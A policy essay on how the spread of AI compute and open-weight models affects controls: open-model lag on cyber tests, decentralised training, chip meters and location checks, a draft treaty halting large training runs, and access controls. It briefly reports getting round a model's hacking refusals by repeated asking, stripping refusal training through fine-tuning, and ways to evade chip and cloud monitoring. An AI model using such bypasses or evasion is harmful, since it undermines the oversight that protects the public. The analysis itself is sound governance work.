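Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, matched closed models that were four months older on the 70 short tasks. On a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI gives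 the longer attacks less weight because it has fewer of them.

Newer results suggest that the lag has stayed roughly the same while the models have become much more capable. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the open-weight model matched a closed one from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. That put it about five months behind on this test, although it was only about two months behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights were released.

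However, tests by CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found a shorter lag in cybersecurity than overall. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar overall to a closed model from December 2025, but similar in cyber skills to one from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity.

Many of these figures may understate how far behind open-weight models are. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months when the questions are public and eight to ten when they are private. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, even unintentionally, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

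Even a lag of ten months is short for anyone trying to prepare for a dangerous capability. In a test listed by Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes reached users. It did this for six versions, at about $1,000 each.

### Running a model takes far less than training one

A single gaming card would need about 2,300 years to perform the operations used to train Kimi K2.5, even if it had enough memory, but it can write an answer with a smaller model in seconds. Training also needs much more memory per parameter than running a model, because the developer has to store a correction for every parameter and running averages of past corrections. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so a card that can run a 40-billion-parameter model can fully train one with only about 2 billion.

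This difference is why chip controls do little about models that are already public. The expensive training is done, and anyone can copy the model. A user can also retrain a downloaded model on a small set of examples, which takes a tiny fraction of the original compute and can undo its training to refuse harmful requests. AISI's testers often didn't need to retrain the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, they got around the refusal by asking again a few times.

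Price is not much of an obstacle. AISI estimates that one long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheapest model was less capable.

Running a model for millions of people still takes a lot of computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot, the company behind Kimi K3, stopped taking new subscribers three days after presenting the model because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies share the load by running Kimi K3 on their own chips, but they still need enough chips to serve their users.

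### Could scattered devices train a frontier model?

If AI training could run on ordinary devices connected over the internet, governments would lose much of their ability to control it, because they can't ban the export of hardware that people already own. Gaming cards could supply enough raw computing power. Suppose a run needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and slow connections limit each card to 20% of its full speed. About 290,000 cards could finish the run in 100 days, and each owner would pay roughly $200 for electricity at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour.

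Volunteers have already pooled computing power on roughly that scale for other purposes. Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move, reached about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second in April 2020, when people donated computer time for research on Covid. But its simulations can be split into pieces that computers work on separately for hours. In ordinary AI training, all the chips work on one model and have to combine their corrections to it after every step, often every few seconds.

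For a model with 72 billion parameters, one full set of corrections takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A fast data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can send that in about three seconds, while a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would take 16 hours.

Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before the sites combine their results. The sites can also compress what they send. If they exchange results every 500 steps and compress them a hundredfold, each exchange takes about ten minutes over the home connection, which is slow but workable.

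The American company Prime Intellect used this approach in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. In March 2026 a larger project presented Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. Its developers called the training run the largest of its kind so far. By a common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

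Covenant-72B, which was trained in a decentralised run, used about a twelfth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Kimi K2.5. It used less than a hundredth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5 and about a thousandth of its estimate for Grok 4, both of which are speculative. Decentralised runs have been growing quickly, though. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had less than a year and a half earlier.

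Neither project ran on gaming PCs or phones, mainly because those devices have too little memory. With DiLoCo, every participant needs room for the whole model and the data structures used to train it. For Covenant-72B, that comes to about 1,150 gigabytes at 16 bytes per parameter. The project had about twenty participants at a time, each with a server containing eight B200s, which together have 1,536 gigabytes. Developers can instead divide one model among many small devices, but the devices then have to pass intermediate results to one another constantly over the same slow connections.

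Decentralised training therefore threatens controls that rely on finding large data centres more than it threatens controls on chip supply. A server with eight B200s draws about 14 kilowatts, as much as two home car chargers, so no satellite image would reveal it. An inspector could miss a training run that used a thousand such servers in different buildings. But its organisers would still need to get 8,000 advanced accelerators from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

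A recent change in training methods makes scattered hardware more useful. Developers increasingly improve a model by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Separate machines can run these attempts with little communication. In 2025, Prime Intellect used volunteers' machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion parameters, starting from a model that Alibaba had trained and published. As this kind of training takes up more of the total compute, scattered machines will probably be able to do a larger share of the work, though they would still need a strong model to start from.

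### Who owns the compute?

The number of devices with chips is a poor guide to who can train the largest models. By early 2026, Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity worldwide. Five American companies owned over 70% of it, or at least 10 million H100-equivalents. Matching them in raw arithmetic would take more than 50 million of the best gaming cards, and even all the AI-capable phones shipped by late 2025 would fall far short.

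AI compute is just as concentrated by location. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The 10% in China is about twice the share owned by Chinese companies. The two shares can differ because a data centre in one country can belong to a company from another.

The gap in computing power between large owners and individuals is probably widening. The AI capacity added each year is about 2.5 times what was added the year before, while the number of operations a dollar buys has historically doubled only every two years. Someone who spends the same amount on a home computer every few years therefore falls further behind in computing power, even if the models that computer can run keep improving.

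### Which controls does diffusion weaken?

The spread of cheaper computing most weakens rules that try to keep a fixed level of capability away from people. For instance, the American data-centre rule of November 2026 has a threshold of about 760 H200s. Today, those chips would need more than a year to complete a training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. At Epoch AI's sixfold rate, they could train an equally capable model in under two days by late 2029. Keeping the same threshold would then allow training runs that it now makes impractical, while lowering it would make the rule apply to many more ordinary businesses.

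Controls on how people use a model barely work once its weights are public. A company that runs a closed model can watch for misuse, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Nobody can do these things with a copy on someone else's computer, and restricting chips afterwards does not help because the user may already own a suitable machine.

Controls on the newest and largest models hold up much better. Their developers still need huge numbers of advanced chips, and they have reason to use better algorithms to train more capable models rather than to use fewer chips. A government can require these developers to test models before release, as Pilz and colleagues recommend, and it only has to deal with a handful of companies. It can also limit how many copies of a capable model a rival country runs, since each copy needs chips even if the model's weights are free to download.

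Whether this is enough depends on the danger. Controlling large amounts of compute remains useful if the worst risks come from the most capable models or from running millions of copies. But if a model becomes able to help one person build a biological weapon, having more capable models than that person does not solve the problem, and the control only delays it.

Releasing a model's weights publicly shortens that time. At the sixfold rate, a developer with a thousandth of a leader's compute would need almost four years to train a model as good as the leader's is now. If someone releases the weights of a comparable model after six months, that developer can download them and needs only enough hardware to run the model. For harms that a single copy can cause, decisions about releasing weights may therefore matter more than the number of chips a small developer can buy.

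## What could still be controlled in five or ten years?

Researchers who want to build monitoring into AI chips have a reason to do so while a few companies still make nearly all advanced chips. During that time, a handful of governments could require a new security feature in every one of them.

Ansari rates 20 ways of monitoring AI chips, verifying what their owners claim, or enforcing limits. Five of them show the range:

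| Method | Readiness | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Usable now | Domestic rules |
| Inspectors in data centres | Usable now | Treaties |
| Location checks by software | Near-term | Agreements between countries |
| Meters that count a chip's operations | Needs research | Treaties |
| Training runs that start only if several governments approve | Speculative | Treaties |

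Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty would need most are the least ready. This is mostly right, but inspectors are an important exception. A treaty could begin with them, although it would need a great many.

### Meters and location checks

A meter would count the operations a chip performs and stop the chip when it reaches a licensed total, but no working prototype of a secure meter exists. One design spreads about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip. Each block has up to 40,000 transistors, so together they would use up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. Another design puts a separate guard processor in a sealed enclosure and sends all the chip's data through it. The enclosure is easier to protect, but nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down. Adapting the counters that the H100 already has for finding faults would be cheapest, but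 an owner could tamper with them through the chip's own software.

Location checks are simpler. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. If a chip sold to Singapore were in China, its reply to a server in Singapore would take at least 13 milliseconds, because China is about 2,000 kilometres away at its closest point. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. A slow reply might only mean a bad connection, so someone would still have to investigate. The check also doesn't show who is renting the chip.

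A well-equipped state laboratory could probably defeat either method by opening a chip and altering its circuits. But it would have to do this one chip at a time, and a large training run needs thousands. Ansari therefore thinks it is enough if tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later, as it does with the seals used in nuclear inspections.

### Could they arrive before chip supply disperses?

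Ansari relies on an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop secure meters, and that chips with these meters would take about 4 more years to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, metered chips would be widespread between the middle of 2032 and the start of 2035. Ansari expects manufacturing to stay concentrated enough for governments to require the meters until about 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one. Even the slowest development would be done a year early in the optimistic scenario, but only the fastest would be in time in the pessimistic one, and just barely.

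These dates are rough scenarios. The later one looks more likely if only chip manufacturing matters, since China may not produce extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines at scale until the late 2030s. However, Ansari also lists decentralised training and more efficient algorithms among the trends shortening the time left for control, and these are advancing faster than Chinese lithography.

Older chips without meters are another problem. If the computing capacity added each year keeps growing 2.5-fold, these chips would make up less than 3% of total capacity four years after meters are introduced. But the world already had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by early 2026, and even if most of them wore out, the rest could train very large models.

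Meters could also cause chip supply to spread across more suppliers sooner. A country that buys American chips may not want the United States to be able to monitor those chips, let alone switch them off, and a Chinese supplier could advertise chips without those controls. Location checks are less intrusive and much closer to working, so they have a good chance of being in use within five years. Secure meters would probably arrive in time only if governments started funding them soon and buyers had no good alternative to chips with meters.

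### An agreement to stop large training runs

The most ambitious proposal is a full draft treaty that would take effect without waiting for new chips. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, and they believe that building it with anything like today's methods could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent it from being built, possibly for decades.

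| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run on site |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Banned, with exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about three times as much computation as the upper limit allows. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP.

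Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private person would be affected. The cap works together with the training limits. An H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and a year has about 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so at 40% of full speed 16 of them perform

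16 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 3.2 × 10<sup>7</sup> ≈ 2 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP a year

An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size would therefore need about five years to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues calculate two years, because they assume that the chips run at 50% utilisation and use less precise arithmetic, which is twice as fast. To finish sooner, a secret developer would need a bigger cluster or several small ones linked together, both of which the draft bans. Each participant in the decentralised Covenant-72B project used a server with eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, which would already exceed the cap.

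The plan depends heavily on the chokepoints in chip production. Inspectors would follow new AI chips from the factory to a declared data centre, starting with the makers of processors and high-bandwidth memory. The coalition would also control sales to non-members of any chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process. Read literally, this rule covers phone processors and some car chips, so a country that refused to join could have trouble building ordinary products.

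### Why the agreement restricts research too

A limit on computing power gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, which is slower than Epoch AI's sixfold estimate. Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today. That is 50 times what the largest undeclared cluster can do in a year, and the time until the cluster can train an equally capable model in one year is

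ln 50 / ln 3 ≈ 3.6 years

At the sixfold rate, it is about 2.2 years. A top gaming card has roughly an eightieth of the cluster's raw speed, so if memory were no obstacle, one card could do the same after another four years at the threefold rate.

The coalition could keep lowering the cap, but eventually it would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally wrong in any case. They would rather stop the improvements by banning research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, decentralised training methods and better AI chips. They also worry about sudden advances. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for training by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

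If training keeps getting more efficient at close to its recent rate, a fixed limit on it would work for only a few years. A halt of several decades would therefore require restricting research or repeatedly tightening the limit.

### Liberty, enforcement and politics

The research ban would cover publishing and teaching as well as laboratory work. Officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in their organisations. Scher and colleagues point to American law, which since 1946 has made nuclear weapons information secret from the moment it is created, though they admit that courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. They also mention American export restrictions on encryption, which seem a poor precedent because the mathematics spread anyway.

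They reply that the present course threatens liberty more. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious answer for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

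Enforcement would be hardest for small clusters. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 H100-equivalents and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. Yet 1,000 hidden H100s running at 40% of full speed would pass the banned level in about a month. The treaty would therefore rely on sales records, informers and inspections at short notice, and on the fact that few people know how to train a leading model. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, but about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and some of them could presumably learn how to train such a model.

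The political obstacle is even larger. Scher and colleagues accept that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to sign such a treaty, and propose starting with smaller steps to build trust. Each government would have a veto over the coalition's decisions, and in November 2026 they still could not settle their disputes over who may buy which chips.

Delay also makes the plan less effective. The plan lets existing models keep running, which Scher and colleagues considered acceptable because it was not obvious that models in August 2025 could speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have improved a great deal since then, and nobody can recall the ones people have downloaded. If the coalition waited until an existing model was dangerous, it would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

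### Oversight of how people use models

Limits on training also miss some of what makes a model capable, because a model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a capability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training if the model answers at once, but might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model can do more computation on each question. The second model would be below the European Union's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, above which the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

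The extra work happens in data centres, where cloud providers already record who uses how many chips, and for how long, for billing. A government could require them to check the identity of large customers, as banks do, and to report suspicious patterns. In one test that Ansari cites, a program recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but nobody in the test was trying to fool it. A customer could also split a job among several providers to avoid detection.

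This kind of oversight has a practical advantage over the other chip-based plans because most of the technology already exists. Ansari examined 20 ways to oversee the use of models and found that 15 use technology already in commercial use. It also doesn't matter much who made the chips, because the American companies that own most of the world's AI compute would still have to obey American law even if a dozen countries learned to make advanced accelerators. The best open-weight models are too large for a home computer, so many of their users will rent a server from a provider that can keep records.

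None of the 20 methods is adequate against a state that runs its own data centres, because the state would control the records. The methods also do little to control someone who runs a smaller model at home. And they raise a privacy problem that rules for training mostly avoid, since a provider looking for misuse may have to read what people ask. A record of chip-hours reveals much less, so a government could start with those records and require closer checks only for very large or suspicious customers.

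### Controls on access to models

A government can also restrict the finished model. PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) reports that President Trump signed an order on the security risks of advanced AI on 2 June 2026, less than two weeks after postponing a signing ceremony because he feared that a similar policy could make America lose its technological edge. *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, explains that the government would develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and that developers could give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing.

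Ten days later the administration used export controls to order Anthropic to suspend access to its new models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review. Meanwhile, OpenAI had agreed under government pressure to offer its GPT-5.6 models first to a limited group that officials had vetted. OpenAI said this should not become the normal procedure (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

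Critics on the right and left describe the result as a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, made this argument in June. The left-leaning Center for American Progress makes it too, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and notes that the administration reportedly completed its framework for the voluntary reviews in August but did not publish it. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the president could not require a formal licence without authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt to do so.

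The June events show that this kind of control can work within days. It cut off access to two of the world's most capable models without new chips, inspectors or a treaty. If officials find a serious weakness in a closed model, a short delay gives the developer time to repair it and software companies time to fix the flaws the model could exploit.

But the delay is short, and it only works on companies the government can command. Less than five months after the order, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, the Chinese model that roughly matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. The American order also cut off American customers, some of whom could have used the models for defence. RANE argues that restrictions like these slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models. That harm is easier to justify for a few weeks of repairs than for a lasting ban, which would give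 foreign customers time to switch.

### Preparing for capabilities that spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that governments can keep powerful models in few hands for long. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that trying would make society more fragile, because a single leak would undo the policy and defenders would have had less practice with the technology. They also think that a model often cannot detect misuse. For example, the same persuasive email could be part of an advertising campaign or an attempt to steal a password. The mail system that delivers it is better placed to tell the difference, because it can check who sent the email and where its links lead.

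*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar view because training keeps getting cheaper, so a rule about a fixed level of capability would eventually apply to individuals. The paper still supports controls on the most advanced models, but it calls for society to prepare for the rest.

They divide the preparation into three parts, which fit a simple formula:

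expected harm = attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, for instance through credible threats of punishment. Defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedies limit the damage if it does. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these might be agreements to prosecute hackers across borders, AI tools that detect intruders, and spare equipment with a plan for quick repairs. If cheaper AI leads to four times as many attempts, but better defences halve the chance of success and better remedies halve the damage from each success, the expected harm stays the same.

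The spread of computing into everyday products makes control harder. A browser can install a security fix within hours, but a water meter or an old car may never get one, and AI models can now turn a published fix into a working attack on devices that haven't installed it. Replacing vulnerable devices takes new chips, which may be scarce if many devices need replacing at once. Supplying updates for years after a sale and keeping spare parts are therefore matters of AI policy as well as product safety.

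Scher and colleagues object that some attacks, possibly including biological weapons, will stay much cheaper than any defence. Even where defenders win in the end, attackers may have the better tools first. Under the formula, halving the damage is nowhere near enough if a single success could kill millions of people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current resilience efforts as uneven and largely untested, and finds it uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Resilience is a good answer to fraud and most hacking, where societies can survive some failures and learn from them. It is much weaker against a pandemic, and offers little against a superintelligence that could defeat the defences themselves.

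### How do the options compare?

| Option | What it needs from chip supply | What it can do about ordinary devices | Risks it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meters and location checks | Few chipmakers until the new chips have spread | Almost nothing | Smuggling, secret training runs |
| Limits on training and research | Few chipmakers, and a record of existing chips | Keep them too weak to train dangerous models, if the research ban works | Loss of control to superintelligence |
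| Oversight at cloud providers | Large data centres, whoever made the chips | Nothing about models that run at home | Misuse that needs many chips |
| Controls on access to models | Nothing directly | Nothing once the weights are public | Early misuse of new closed models |
| Resilience | Enough chips for repairs and replacements | Make them harder to attack | Fraud, hacking and other harms people can recover from |

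In five years, around the end of 2031, all of these options will probably still be available. China is unlikely to be making the most advanced lithography machines at scale by then, and the largest training runs will still need huge data centres. But a government that wants secure meters in most chips by that date is already too late, even on the fastest schedule. It would have to use location checks, usage records and inspectors instead.

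The options in 2036 will depend more on what governments do now. Meters will be common only if chipmakers develop them in the next few years. If nobody has restricted research, a limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP will allow far more capable models than it does today, and a cluster too small for inspectors to notice may be able to train models that only the largest companies can train now. Oversight of cloud providers should weaken less, because serving millions of users or running millions of AI agents will still take large data centres, whose owners and locations can be identified.

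These time limits are a good reason to begin with measures that are useful under almost any forecast, such as location checks, records of large cloud customers and longer security support for everyday devices. They cost relatively little, and none requires the United States and China to agree first. They would not stop a determined state from building a superintelligence. Of the options here, only an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose is meant to do that, and it becomes harder to enforce each year as algorithms improve.
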